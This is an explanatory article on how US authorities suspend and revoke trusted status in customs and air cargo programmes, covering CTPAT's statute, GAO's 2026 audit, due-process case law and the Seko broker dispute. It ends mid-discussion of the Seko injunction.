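# Suspending and revoking trusted status: customs, air cargo and verified compute customers

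## What trusted status is and what it means to lose it

Trusted status is a designation that a public authority gives a firm it has vetted. The firm opens its security practices to inspection, and in return the authority checks the firm's goods less often or lets it carry out a security task itself. Customs and aviation authorities in the United States and the European Union run such programmes for importers, carriers, warehouses and others who move goods. They can withdraw the status temporarily or permanently, and the rules for doing so differ considerably between programmes.

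Authorities pre-approve firms because they have too few inspectors to check everyone. In customs, the best-known American example is the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), a voluntary programme run by US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). It had almost 11,000 members in August 2025, according to *Supply Chain Security* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. CBP reviews a member's practices against minimum security criteria and may then lower the risk score of its shipments, so that officers open fewer of them and can spend the time on firms that look riskier or that they know little about.

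Suppose, for example, that customs officers can open 100 of every 1,000 containers. If they pick at random, each container has a 10 per cent chance of inspection. Now suppose that trusted firms send half of the containers and officers open only 10 of those 500. A trusted firm's container then has a 2 per cent chance of inspection. Officers can use the other 90 inspections on the remaining 500 containers, which raises the chance for those to 18 per cent with no extra officers. This works well as long as the vetting is right, but a smuggler who gets inside a trusted firm is only a ninth as likely to have a container inspected as an unknown firm is.

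Air cargo has a similar shortage. In 2007 Congress ordered the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the US agency that approves the security programmes of air cargo firms, to set up a system within three years for screening all cargo on passenger aircraft. TSA's *Cargo Programs* explains that the level of security must match that for checked baggage. Passenger aircraft then carried about 12 million pounds of cargo a day. In the preamble to *Air Cargo Screening* (2009), the rule that put the system in place, TSA concluded that airlines could not screen that much by themselves and that forcing them to try would cause backlogs and missed flights. So it began to certify shippers, manufacturers and warehouses to screen cargo away from the airport and keep it secure until an airline takes it over. When TSA (2023) announced an expansion of the programme, it said one benefit was less additional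 screening later in the supply chain.

The two examples differ in what a firm stands to lose. An importer that drops out of CTPAT can go on importing, though officers will open its containers more often. A warehouse that loses its certification can no longer screen cargo, so someone else must screen it before it flies on a passenger aircraft. The fallback is the treatment a firm receives after it loses trusted status. It may be ordinary inspection, a requirement to get a licence for each transaction, or exclusion from the activity. Much of the argument over how careful an authority must be depends on which fallback applies.

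### The steps of a withdrawal

The programmes use different names and different deadlines, but most withdrawals contain some or all of the same seven steps:

1. A trigger gives the authority reason to doubt the firm. It might be a drug seizure, a failed audit, a false statement in an application or a piece of intelligence.
2. The authority may take an interim measure, such as pausing the firm's benefits, while it finds out what happened.
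3. It sends the firm a notice, a written statement of what it alleges and what it means to do.
4. The firm replies with its own facts and arguments. In EU law a firm's entitlement to do this before an adverse decision is the right to be heard, and American law has close equivalents.
5. The authority decides.
6. The firm appeals, first to a more senior official in most programmes and later perhaps to a court.
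7. The authority reinstates the firm, or the firm applies afresh. Before restoring status the authority may ask for a corrective action plan, which is a dated list of repairs that it then checks.

The decision in step 5 can take two main forms. A suspension temporarily removes trusted status or its benefits and leaves the firm a way to regain them. A revocation ends the status, so the firm must apply again (some programmes call this removal or withdrawal). A suspension that lasts a year with no stated conditions for return may harm a firm more than a revocation followed by a quick new application, so the length of a suspension and the conditions for ending it matter as well as the label.

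In an emergency withdrawal, the authority revokes a firm's status first and lets the firm respond afterwards. TSA can withdraw its approval of a security programme this way under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Civil Aviation Security* (2002) if it finds an aviation security emergency that requires immediate action.

A stay is an order or rule that keeps a decision from taking effect while an appeal is pending, so a firm with a stay keeps its trusted status until someone has reviewed the decision. If an appeal takes six months and there is no stay, the firm operates under the fallback for those six months even if it wins. A generous right of appeal with no stay may therefore do little for a firm whose customers leave in the first week.

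### Two kinds of error

An authority can go wrong by leaving a compromised firm trusted, which appears to have happened in CTPAT. GAO found that one member had a security incident in 2021 and CBP took no action against it. The member was then involved in dozens more incidents before CBP suspended it two years later. Throughout that time, its membership made it eligible for the lighter checks that CBP reserves for firms it considers low-risk.

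The opposite error is to take trusted status away from a firm that deserves it. The firm's goods wait longer at the border, its customers may move to a rival that still has the status, and its reputation may suffer even if the authority later admits the mistake. The programme suffers too, because CTPAT members can report their own incidents to CBP, and a firm that expects to lose its status for an honest report has a reason to keep quiet.

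A stricter threshold for action catches more compromised firms early but also penalizes more firms that were not at fault. GAO counted 480 CTPAT members with at least one security incident in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, using CBP data that it found incomplete, and 320 of them had exactly one. Suspension at the first incident would have affected all 480, and some of the 320 were presumably carriers whose trucks or aircraft a customer had used to hide something. Waiting for a second incident would have spared those 320, but it would also have let every compromised firm keep its status after its first incident.

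Only better evidence reduces both kinds of error at once, which is the practical case for notice and reply. The firm often knows things the authority does not, such as who packed the container, which seal was on it and whether the driver still works there. But gathering evidence takes time, and the first kind of error gets worse every week. An interim measure is an attempt to get around this problem. The authority can justify a mild, easily reversed measure on thin evidence, but a measure that amounts to the full loss of status in effect imposes the final decision on the firm before the inquiry has begun.

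### How much process is due

American constitutional law has a general test for striking this balance, which comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The Constitution forbids the government from depriving a person of liberty or property without due process of law, and the Court had to decide what process was required before the government stopped a man's disability benefits.

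The facts of Eldridge's case follow the seven steps rather closely. In March 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire about his health. After collecting reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, it wrote to him that it had tentatively found that his disability had ended. The letter gave the agency's reasons and offered him time to submit more evidence. He disputed the finding in writing, but the agency stood by it, and in July the Social Security Administration told him that his payments would end after that month. He could ask for reconsideration and eventually for a hearing before an administrative law judge, but his payments would already have stopped. Eldridge instead went to court and argued that he had to be given a hearing before the payments ended.

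He lost. In reaching that result the Court set out three factors to weigh:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that additional safeguards would cost.

On the private interest, the U.S. Supreme Court compared Eldridge with the welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), who had won a right to a hearing before their payments stopped. Those people might have had nothing to live on while they waited. Disability benefits do not depend on need, and a worker who won his appeal would receive full back payment, so Eldridge stood to lose only the use of the money in the meantime. The Court conceded that this could cause hardship, since the wait for a decision after a hearing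 exceeded a year.

On the risk of error, the Court thought medical reports were a fairly reliable basis for a decision on paper and a hearing would add little. Both sides had cited statistics on how often appeals succeeded, which put the reversal rate at 58.6 per cent or 3.3 per cent depending on the method of counting, and the Court gave such figures limited weight. It also held that the rules must fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", so a procedure does not become unconstitutional because it went badly wrong for one person.

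The government would have to pay for a hearing for everyone who asked, and would keep paying ineligible people while they waited. Justice Brennan, dissenting, called the majority's view of the hardship speculative. According to the record he cited, the Eldridges had lost their house to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and the family was sleeping in one bed.

In rough terms, the core of the test is that a safeguard is worth having if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the amount by which the safeguard lowers the chance of a wrongful cut-off, *L* is the loss from one such cut-off, and *C* is the cost of the safeguard to the government and the public. If a hearing would reduce wrongful revocations from 10 per cent of cases to 4 per cent, and each one costs a firm $1 million, then the hearing is worth $60,000 per case. The Court itself did not use a formula. It said financial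 cost alone could not settle the question, and it gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgment of the officials who run a programme.

The factors on both sides carry more weight for a trusted firm than they did for Eldridge. A firm that wins its appeal may regain its status, but it does not automatically receive compensation for delayed shipments or lost contracts, so *L* may be large. *C* is also higher, because it includes the risk that a compromised firm will use its status during the hearing, whereas delay in a benefits case wastes some money at worst.

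### Whether any process is due

All this assumes that the Constitution protects what the firm is losing. The leading authority on that question is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972). A state university in Wisconsin hired David Roth to teach for one academic year, then declined to rehire him and gave him no reason or hearing. The lower courts weighed his interest in the job against the university's interest in acting summarily, and found for Roth. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the right to a hearing depends first on the nature of the interest, not its weight. Roth had that right only if he was losing "liberty" or "property" in the constitutional sense, however badly he wanted the job.

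Property here includes benefits as well as land and money, but a person must have "a legitimate claim of entitlement" to the benefit, not just a hope or expectation of it. Such a claim comes from a source outside the Constitution, such as a statute or a contract. Roth had no claim to be rehired because his appointment ended on 30 June. A professor who has tenure, or who is dismissed in the middle of a contract, does have a protected interest.

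A trusted firm's position therefore depends heavily on the wording of its programme. The U.S. Supreme Court expressly rejected the distinction between rights and privileges in *Roth*, so calling the status a mere privilege does not settle the matter. A firm that loses a fixed-term approval mid-term, under a programme with published criteria for who qualifies, looks more like the dismissed professor, while a firm whose status the authority may end whenever it sees fit looks more like Roth. The CTPAT statute, in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, has features of both, since the head of CBP "may" deny benefits to a member that falls short but must also set up procedures to protect members before revocation.

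Two older cases cited in the *Roth* opinions are closer to trusted status than a teaching job is, and they differ on whether a hearing is required. In *Goldsmith v. Board of Tax Appeals*, a tax tribunal had published rules on who could practise before it but kept discretion to refuse anyone. Chief Justice Taft wrote that the rules gave an applicant enough of a claim to require notice and a hearing, although the Court decided the case on other grounds. In *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), the Court allowed a military installation to withdraw a cook's access without a hearing. Her employer was ready to place her at another of its restaurants, and her interest in that one job did not outweigh the government's authority over the base.

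A firm without a property interest may still have a liberty interest, depending partly on why its status was withdrawn. In *Roth*, the Court said the case would have been different if the university had accused the teacher of dishonesty or barred him from all other state universities. Someone whose good name is at stake must have a chance to clear it. An authority therefore takes less legal risk if it removes a firm quietly than if it publishes an accusation of fraud.

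Even a protected interest does not always guarantee a hearing beforehand. The U.S. Supreme Court recognised "extraordinary situations" in which the government may act first and hear the person later, which leaves room under the Constitution for emergency withdrawal. The Court expressed no view on whether a hearing or a statement of reasons would have been wise. The Constitution sets only minimum requirements, and a legislature or agency may offer more.

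These constitutional limits apply to government. A private company that drops a customer owes whatever its contract and ordinary law require. This difference matters for verified compute customers, who would be customers of firms that rent out processors for AI work. Someone would check their identity, ownership and intended use in advance, and they would get easier or larger access in return. Such customers exist mainly in proposals and in companies' private access programmes.

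## CTPAT: the statute, CBP's practice and the 2026 audit

CTPAT began in November 2001 as CBP's own project, and Congress gave it a legal basis in the SAFE Port Act of 2006. One section of that Act, now section 967 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, covers members that fall short of the program's requirements. It sets some details precisely, such as how many days a firm has to appeal, but leaves most of the rest to CBP, including nearly everything about what the agency must do for a firm before acting against it.

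### Section 967 clause by clause

Subsection (a) covers the ordinary case. If a member's security measures "fail to meet any of the requirements" of the programme, the Commissioner, who heads CBP, may deny it benefits "in whole or in part". A single failure, found at any time, is enough, but the Commissioner does not have to act on it. He can also deny only some benefits, so a trucking firm might lose its access to the fast lanes at the border but keep its lower risk score.

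Under subsection (a), the ground for action is a failure in the firm's security measures. A drug seizure may be evidence of such a failure, but is not itself one. A firm whose seals, fences and driver checks all met the criteria could argue that subsection (a) doesn't let CBP deny it benefits just because a smuggler got past them. I doubt this argument would help many firms. The minimum criteria fall into twelve groups, from cargo seals to cybersecurity and staff training, and an investigator looking for a lapse after a seizure can probably find one.

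Congress then ordered the Commissioner to develop procedures that give members "appropriate protections" before CBP revokes their benefits. It did not define the phrase, and the section does not mention written notice, access to evidence, time to reply or a hearing. Only the timing is definite, and even that is open to argument, because the Commissioner may "deny" benefits but owes protections only before benefits are "revoked". The text can be read either way on whether a temporary pause is a revocation. CBP could argue that it is not, and so needs no procedure beforehand. A firm could answer that a member loses its benefits as soon as a pause begins, and that Congress would hardly have ordered protections that CBP can avoid by choosing another word.

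Under the last sentence of the subsection, these protections may not restrict the Commissioner's ability to act to protect national security. This is a broad power of emergency withdrawal, because he does not have to make any particular finding first and the section does not define national security. However, the exception is attached to the procedures that come before revocation, and the right of appeal is in a separate subsection with no such exception. On the plain wording, then, a member that loses its benefits under subsection (a) for national-security reasons has no guaranteed chance to respond beforehand but can still appeal afterwards.

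Subsection (b) is stricter. The Commissioner "shall suspend or expel" a member that knowingly gives CBP false or misleading information during validation, when CBP specialists check the firm's practices on site. He still chooses which penalty to impose and how long it lasts. The subsection doesn't cover honest mistakes, and it seems not to cover lies told at other times, such as during an inquiry into a seizure. CBP would have to deal with those lies under subsection (a).

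CBP may also publish the names of firms that it has suspended or expelled for false information, but only after the appeal process is over. This is the only place where Congress made CBP wait for an appeal. The rule fits the distinction in *Roth* between losing a benefit and losing a good name. A firm that CBP wrongly accuses of lying can try to clear itself before the accusation appears in the Federal Register, although it may have lost its status months earlier.

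Under subsection (c), a firm can appeal to the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes CBP. It has 90 days to appeal a decision under subsection (a) and 30 days to appeal a decision about false information. The Secretary must decide either appeal within 180 days of filing. Congress set no consequence for a late decision and did not provide for a stay during the appeal.

### From the trigger to reinstatement

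CBP filled in much of this outline in a notice to the trade, which appears in full in GHY Tradelines' *C-TPAT Information Update* (2009). It listed four kinds of trigger:

- seizures of drugs and other security incidents, such as human smuggling;
- failed validations and other breaches of the programme's requirements;
- missing, false or misleading information;
- acts or omissions that show a lack of commitment to the programme.

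The last of these could cover almost anything. CBP also wrote that it "must take immediate action" against members that do not comply, which is stronger than the "may" in the statute. GAO later confirmed that CBP has the power to suspend or remove such members but is not legally required to.

The programme's director at headquarters decides whether to suspend or remove a firm, using reports and recommendations from field managers. In aggravated cases, such as when a firm gives false information or flagrantly disregards the rules, the director may remove it immediately. For serious but less egregious failings, the director suspends the firm and gives it a chance to regain its status.

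A firm may be affected before CBP makes any decision. According to the same notice, CBP normally responds to an incident by pausing benefits while its staff investigate what went wrong, a step called a post-incident analysis. The paused benefits include the Free and Secure Trade (FAST) lanes at land borders and the allowances that lower a shipment's risk score. During the review, the firm can still show as "Certified" in CBP's online status system, according to *CTPAT Suspensions*, a guide from CT Strategies, a consultancy that employs former CTPAT directors.

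This arrangement protects a firm that turns out to be blameless, because customers who look it up see nothing wrong. But those customers are relying on a certification that CBP itself has temporarily and partly stopped relying on. The firm may also have little to appeal, because the 90-day appeal period starts with a "decision", and a firm whose trucks no longer get the fast lane may not have received one.

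CBP gives more warning to firms that are only late with paperwork. Each member must keep a security profile, in which it describes how it meets the criteria, up to date in CBP's portal. According to CT Strategies, a firm that falls behind gets automatic emails, several follow-ups from its assigned specialist and a final warning that usually allows 7 to 14 days. CBP suspends the firm only if the profile is still incomplete after that. The firm therefore has notice and a chance to fix the problem, and CBP risks very little by waiting because a late form is not much of a threat.

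After a security incident, a firm may receive the letter explaining the reasons for its suspension only when it is suspended. The letter also sets out what the firm must do to regain its status. PCB's *Are You At Risk For Losing Your Certification In C-TPAT?* (2013) reports CBP's assurance that its staff contact a firm extensively before suspending or removing it and continue to help it afterwards. CBP gave this assurance in a document it issued partly because trucking associations had complained about how promptly it acted. Such informal contact can be useful, but the firm does not know what it has to answer unless CBP tells it the actual allegation.

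Suspensions appear to usually last 90 days. Trains' *Customs agency suspends BNSF and Union Pacific from anti-terrorism partnership* reported that CBP suspended two large railways for that long. According to Jeff Stagl, managing editor of the trade magazine *Progressive Railroading*, a suspended firm has 90 days to respond to the recommendations and action items in its suspension letter, and CBP removes it from the program if it fails to respond or responds inadequately. One air carrier in GAO's audit stayed suspended for longer, about six months.

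To return after an incident, a firm must agree to a corrective action plan and consent to unannounced visits by CTPAT staff to check its progress. After a failed validation, it must show that it has fixed every vulnerability before CBP fully reinstates it. CBP sometimes reinstates a firm temporarily and conditionally, as it did with the logistics company Seko, according to International Trade Today's *Seko Logistics to Continue Lawsuit, Says CBP Still Hasn't Provided Reasons* (2024).

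Sources disagree about how long a removed firm must wait before it can reapply. Stagl gives one year. *CTPAT Withdrawal, Suspension, and Removal*, a guide by Veroot, which sells compliance services, gives a typical wait of several years. Section 967 contains no figure, so CBP presumably sets the wait by policy, and it may vary from case to case.

Suspension hurts some firms more than others. CBP suspended the container line MSC after officers found large amounts of cocaine on two of its ships in the same year. MSC told customers to expect only minimal disruption, perhaps with extra inspections of some containers from South and Central America, according to FreightWaves' *MSC loses preferred customs status over cocaine bust on ship (with video)*. MSC had reason to play the matter down, but a customs expert whom FreightWaves consulted also expected little effect, because CTPAT is voluntary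 and MSC could go on trading without it.

### An appeal that outlasts the suspension

Suppose CBP suspends a firm for 90 days on 1 March. The firm thinks CBP has the facts wrong and appeals on 10 March. If CBP accepts the firm's corrective action plan, the suspension ends on 30 May, but the Secretary has until 6 September to decide the appeal. The firm can serve the whole suspension, return to the programme and wait another three months to learn whether CBP should have suspended it. If the firm takes its full 90 days to prepare the appeal, the decision may not come until 26 November.

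Winning an appeal late still helps a firm because it can correct the firm's record. CT Strategies lists a history of noncompliance among the factors that CBP weighs when it considers an immediate suspension. But a corrective action plan is the faster route to reinstatement, so even a firm that believes it did nothing wrong has a strong incentive to sign one.

In its 2009 notice, CBP blurred the two routes by inviting firms to use an appeal either to correct a mistake of fact or to show how they had fixed the problem. It also directed appeals to its headquarters and promised a decision "in a timely fashion", whereas Congress had required the Secretary to decide appeals within 180 days. The Secretary may well have delegated the task, but a firm must still ask the agency that suspended it to reconsider.

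CBP runs other programmes with quicker appeals and, in some cases, a stay. One is the Automated Broker Interface, through which customs brokers and importers file entries electronically. Under section 143.8 of the customs regulations, reproduced in FindLaw's *Appeal of suspension or revocation*, a firm that appeals within 10 days of the notice keeps its access until CBP decides the appeal. This does not apply if CBP determines that the firm gained access through fraud or a misstatement of material fact, or that its continued access would pose a potential risk of significant harm to the system. An Assistant Commissioner must give a written decision with reasons within 30 working days or notify the firm of an extension.

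Section 118.23 concerns centralized examination stations, privately run sites where CBP officers inspect cargo. Under the current text in eCFR's *Appeal to the Assistant Commissioner; procedure; status of CES operations*, an immediate suspension stays in force throughout the appeal, but a proposed revocation on any of five listed grounds cannot take effect until the operator has lost its appeal. Once a suspension or revocation takes effect, the operator must stop work and ensure that goods already on the site go to another location for inspection, which protects importers not involved in the dispute.

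| | CTPAT benefits (section 967) | Electronic filing (section 143.8) | Examination stations (section 118.23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to appeal | 90 days, or 30 in false-information cases | 10 days | 10 calendar days |
| Time to decide | 180 days | 30 working days, extendable | 30 working days, extendable |
| Status during the appeal | No stay in the statute | The firm keeps its access, except for fraud, material misstatement or risk of significant harm | Immediate suspension continues; revocation on the listed grounds waits |

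The lack of a stay in CTPAT is easier to defend than the 180 days CBP has to decide an appeal. A suspended member can still import, whereas a broker that cannot file electronically, or an examination station that must close, may lose most of its business. A decision within 30 working days, or about six weeks, would cut a mistaken 90-day suspension roughly in half, and CBP would not have to keep treating a suspect firm as trusted in the meantime.

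A CTPAT member might also seek protection under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies generally. The Act normally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply before withdrawing the licence, with exceptions for wilful conduct and public safety. In its proposed rule *Establishment of Due Process Procedures on License-Like Processes*, CBP reasoned that three customs privileges (entry filer codes, immediate delivery and remote location filing) are akin to licences because firms must meet eligibility requirements to use them. CTPAT has eligibility requirements too. CBP could reply that firms can import without CTPAT, so membership permits nothing that the law would otherwise forbid, except perhaps the use of a faster lane.

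### What the audit counted

The best evidence of how CBP uses these powers is GAO's audit of January 2026. Congress ordered the audit in a law on a CTPAT pilot programme, and GAO began work on it in October 2024. GAO analysed three sources for fiscal years 2020 to 2024: CBP's database of seizures, a spreadsheet in which CTPAT headquarters logs incidents involving members, and the portal records of suspensions and removals. It also read detailed records for five randomly chosen members, reviewed CBP's written procedures and interviewed officials at headquarters.

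GAO counted about 215,000 security incidents in the cargo supply chain over the five years. Roughly 2,200 of them, or 1 per cent, involved CTPAT members. These figures don't establish that members are far safer than other firms, even though members accounted for more than half of American imports by value in fiscal year 2023. Four-fifths of all the incidents involved express carriers, so parcels dominate the total, and they presumably make up a much smaller share of trade by value. CBP also opens fewer of its members' shipments, so it will find less of what is in them. The headquarters log leaves out incidents that field offices discovered or that members reported themselves.

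Trends over time are also hard to interpret. Incidents involving members rose fourfold between fiscal years 2023 and 2024, but officials told GAO that around that time CTPAT had begun recording seizures of fentanyl precursors and goods with small trademark violations. Drugs accounted for just under half of incidents over the whole period, more than any other type.

Air and sea carriers made up less than 1 per cent of members but accounted for about 60 per cent of members' involvement in incidents. The 31 air carriers with any incident had 888 entries, about 29 each, while the 49 importers had 61, little more than one each. An airline carries goods for thousands of shippers, so it has many more chances than an importer to carry something illegal. A rule that suspended every firm at its fifth incident would almost inevitably suspend large carriers but hardly ever an importer. A fair threshold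 would need to account for how much cargo a firm handles, or whether the firm was at fault.

A post-incident analysis is meant to establish who was at fault, and CBP's guidance called for one after every incident involving a member. GAO found that staff had completed 35 in five years, for fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents. Officials said that the guidance was out of date and that they carried out an analysis only when the programme's leaders told them to, after first asking the member for information. This may have been sensible for minor seizures, but it means that CBP usually decided what to do about a firm without the analysis its own guidance called for.

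### Who lost status, and who kept it

GAO reported that CBP suspended or removed 166 of the 480 members with incidents, or 35 per cent. That share may be too high, because GAO also gives 166 as the number of enforcement records it reviewed, and it found 30 instances in which the same suspension appeared more than once. If each instance contains one surplus record, about 136 separate actions remain, and the share falls to 28 per cent at most. Counting seven missing records would raise it slightly. GAO concluded that the data were not reliable enough for its purposes. Its total also does not separate suspensions from removals.

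Ninety-nine of the 166 records also lacked at least one entry, and 59 did not show what type of incident had led to the action. In 24 of those 59, staff noted that they had removed a firm over a security incident but not what kind. A firm appealing such a removal would be contesting a decision whose basis CBP had not properly recorded in its own system, though the letter to the firm may have contained more. Where the information was recorded, most actions concerned drug smuggling, and most incidents had occurred at the south-west border.

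An air carrier kept its CTPAT status for two years after officers seized prescription medication it had carried in September 2021. CTPAT staff recorded that they would not analyse the incident and gave no reason. The carrier was involved in 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023, and in another three while it was suspended. CBP reinstated it in April 2024. The carrier was involved in a new incident the same day, and by the end of September it had been involved in 76 since its reinstatement. GAO found no sign of further action against the carrier in that period.

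This may be a failure of enforcement, but some of the 76 incidents probably reflect CBP's broader recording in 2024, and an airline can have many seizures without being at fault in any of them. CBP may have had good reasons for suspending the carrier in 2023 and taking no action against it in 2024, but nobody can tell because staff did not write them down. GAO examined the files of five members and found eight incidents that staff had declined to investigate without explanation.

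Officials told GAO that they decide each case on the totality of the circumstances, and that they try to fix security problems with a member before they punish it. GAO objected that CBP had no clear, documented criteria for choosing between suspension, removal and no action. GAO was mainly concerned that repeat offenders could stay in the programme. The lack of criteria also hurts firms that CBP suspends, because they cannot easily show on appeal that CBP treated them more harshly than others in the same position, and they have a weaker claim to a property interest under *Roth*.

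### What CBP has changed since

GAO made six recommendations, and the Department of Homeland Security agreed with all of them. The department at first replied that CTPAT already had an annual workload plan, but that plan covered only revalidations. CBP officials had not known that the SAFE Port Act also required a plan for the programme's full workload. GAO now lists all six recommendations as implemented, based on documents that CBP supplied between February and May 2026.

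| GAO's recommendation | CBP's response |
|---|---|
| Oversee the completeness of incident data, including field and self-reported incidents | Quarterly audits of a random sample of incidents (April) |
| Set and document criteria for investigations and enforcement | Operating procedures and a table linking types of incident to enforcement actions (May) |
| Correct the records of suspensions and removals | The quarterly audits also cover enforcement entries (April) |
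| Review the minimum security criteria every year | A written procedure for the review (April) |
| Match resources to workload in an annual plan | A work plan for fiscal year 2027 (April) |
| Adopt a five-year plan with measurable goals | A strategic plan with performance measures (February) |

Some of these changes were long overdue. CBP had updated the minimum criteria only once since 2001, and its last published strategic plan for CTPAT dated from November 2004. The quarterly audits seem a modest remedy for bad records, because they check only a sample for errors after the data has been entered. GAO had suggested automatic checks that would catch errors as staff typed them in.

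For a firm at risk of suspension, the new enforcement criteria matter most. CBP's procedures now identify what staff should consider for immediate suspensions, partial suspensions and removals. CBP's Vetting Threshold table pairs each type of incident with an enforcement action, and officials said they also weigh aggravating and mitigating factors and the findings of their investigation. If the table goes by type of incident alone, one drug seizure counts the same against an importer with ten containers a year as against an airline with thousands of flights, and staff will have to rely on those other factors to account for the difference.

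The criteria will help CBP's staff treat similar cases alike even if members never see them. But a firm answering a suspension letter needs to see them to argue that CBP put its case in the wrong row of the table. GAO accepted the new procedures within months of its audit, before CBP could have made a full year of decisions under them.

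## Suspended CTPAT members: Seko, two railways and Canadian truckers

CBP keeps its enforcement actions confidential unless a firm challenges them in court, according to the law firm Sidley Austin (2024). Most public accounts of a suspension therefore come from the firms that lost their status. The fullest record is about Seko, a customs broker and freight forwarder in Illinois, because it sued. Seko moves more than 14 million parcels a month and serves online retailers such as Shein, according to Supply Chain Dive.

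Seko lost its place in both CTPAT and Entry Type 86 within days. CBP began Entry Type 86 as a test in August 2019 to cope with a surge in small parcels. At the time, one person could import up to $800 of goods a day free of duty. Sidley Austin counts 134 million such low-value shipments in fiscal year 2015 and more than a billion in 2023. Brokers in the test got faster clearance in return for sending CBP up to ten items of data about each shipment, including the shipper, the recipient and the tariff code.

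A broker in the test also acted as the importer of record, so it was responsible to CBP for what its client said was in the parcel. Sidley Austin thought this unfair, since a broker cannot see inside the parcels and has to trust the client's description. In January 2024 CBP added that it could suspend or remove any filer that posed "an unacceptable compliance risk". In May it used that power against several brokers, about half a dozen according to FreightWaves' *Seko Logistics takes CBP to court over e-commerce enforcement*.

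### What CBP told Seko, and when

CBP had been looking at Seko's filings for almost a year. In July 2023 it asked for the documents behind 10 Type 86 entries and then told Seko it had found "significant non-compliant" filings among them. Seko alleged that CBP gave no specifics and never answered the company's proposed plan to fix the problem, according to International Trade Today's *Customs Broker Seko Sues to Overturn Type 86, CTPAT Suspensions*. On 22 January 2024 CBP asked for the documents behind another 10 entries, and Seko said it heard nothing more about them.

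Most of the later dates come from Judge Claire Kelly's 2024 opinion in *Seko Customs Brokerage, Inc. v. United States*, a case in the Court of International Trade, which hears customs disputes.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 May | CBP suspends Seko from CTPAT for 90 days |
| 20 May | CBP suspends Seko from Entry Type 86 for 90 days, starting on 27 May by Seko's account |
| 23 May | Seko asks CBP to reconsider both suspensions |
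| 29 May | Seko warns CBP that it will go to court in two days |
| 31 May | CBP conditionally reinstates Seko in both programmes for 90 days |
| 1 June | Seko sues |
| 11 June | CBP gives Seko detailed facts about the alleged violations |
| 15 July | Kelly refuses an injunction |
| 24 July | Seko submits a remedial plan, which CBP rejects |
| 29 August | The conditional reinstatement is due to end |
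| 3 September | Seko drops the suit |

In its May letters, CBP gave only a general reason, writing that Seko's Type 86 filings contained data that did not match the corresponding manifests, which put "revenue and admissibility" at risk. The details came 25 days after the CTPAT suspension and 11 days after CBP had let Seko back in. They covered seizures of illicit goods, inadequate or wrong tariff descriptions, faulty signatures on powers of attorney (the documents in which clients authorise a broker to act for them) and shipments that took a recipient over the daily limit.

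A firm can respond to facts like these by checking the signature on a power of attorney or arguing that a description was good enough, but it can do very little about a charge of inconsistent data somewhere in millions of parcels. The delay also left Seko less time to fix the problems. CBP gave it 30 days from its reinstatement to produce and carry out an action plan, and 11 of those days had passed before Seko knew in detail what the plan had to fix. CBP later extended the deadline to 31 July.

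Seko was out of CTPAT for 14 days and, if its own dates are right, out of Entry Type 86 for only four. But the conditional period was due to end two weeks after the original CTPAT suspension would have ended. Seko could work normally during that time, although it had to tell clients that its status might not last beyond August.

SEKO Logistics (2024) said publicly that CBP reinstated it only after it threatened to sue. The timing supports this, since CBP made the offer in reply to the warning of 29 May. But Seko had asked CBP to reconsider six days earlier, so the threat may not have been the only reason.

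### The case for each side

Seko argued that it could not answer charges that CBP had not specified. It relied on the Administrative Procedure Act's requirement of written notice and a chance to comply, and on the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. It also objected to the conditional reinstatement, because agreeing to remedy the alleged violations would mean accepting that they had occurred. Seko said CBP had not proved them and had got some of them wrong.

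Seko also cited a compliance rate above 99.999 per cent, without explaining how it calculated this. Even at that rate, up to 140 of 14 million parcels a month could break the rules. CBP opens only a small share of such parcels, so a rate based on the violations CBP found would overstate compliance. A high rate is some reason to doubt that Seko was careless, but it doesn't refute an allegation about particular seizures.

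International Trade Today's *US Tells CIT to Dismiss Suit on Temporary Type 86 Suspension* sets out the government's reasons for asking the court to dismiss the case. The government said the case was moot because Seko was back in both programmes and had the details it wanted. It also said Seko had sued too early. In its view, CBP had not made a final decision, since Seko still had to submit its plan and would get a chance to appeal, and a temporary suspension had no direct legal consequences.

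These two arguments leave a suspended firm very little time to sue. During the suspension, the government can say the decision isn't final, and after a conditional reinstatement, it can say there is nothing left to decide. CBP could then suspend a firm for 90 days on a vague letter, and no court would consider whether the letter was good enough. American courts sometimes hear disputes that become moot before a court can decide them, but Kelly never reached the question of whether this was one. The government's better point was that CBP might correct its own mistake faster than a judge could, and CBP had lifted the suspensions before Seko filed suit.

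Finally, the government argued that Seko had no property interest in taking part in a voluntary test. CBP had set up the test to try out a new procedure and had kept wide discretion to drop a filer. The government said that only "explicitly mandatory language" would have limited that discretion enough to create an entitlement, and that Seko could not create one by spending money on software and staff.

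Under *Roth*, this argument looks strong for Entry Type 86, where a filer had little more than a hope that CBP would keep it on. It is weaker for CTPAT because section 967 provides protections and a right of appeal. A court could accept everything the government said about the test and still find that a CTPAT member has a protected interest.

Seko also claimed that CBP had damaged its reputation by leaking an internal memo about the suspension. CBP did not publicly name the brokers, but this did little to protect Seko, because The Information reported that it was one of them. FreightWaves noted that Seko was the only one publicly identified. Seko also put the allegations on the public record by suing, though both sides filed some papers confidentially.

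### Why lost business was not irreparable harm

On 15 July Kelly decided only whether to grant a preliminary injunction, an order that protects one side until the court has decided the case. For a suspended firm, this has the same effect as a stay, but the firm has to persuade a judge to grant it. It must show that it is likely to win, that it will suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of interests favours it and that the order serves the public interest. A firm that cannot show irreparable harm loses, however strong the rest of its case is.

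At first Seko asked for the facts, a reasonable time to respond, and confidentiality. CBP had provided the first two by July and the government was filing sensitive papers under seal, so Kelly held that these requests were moot. By then Seko had changed its request and wanted CBP to reinstate it without conditions until CBP proved its case.

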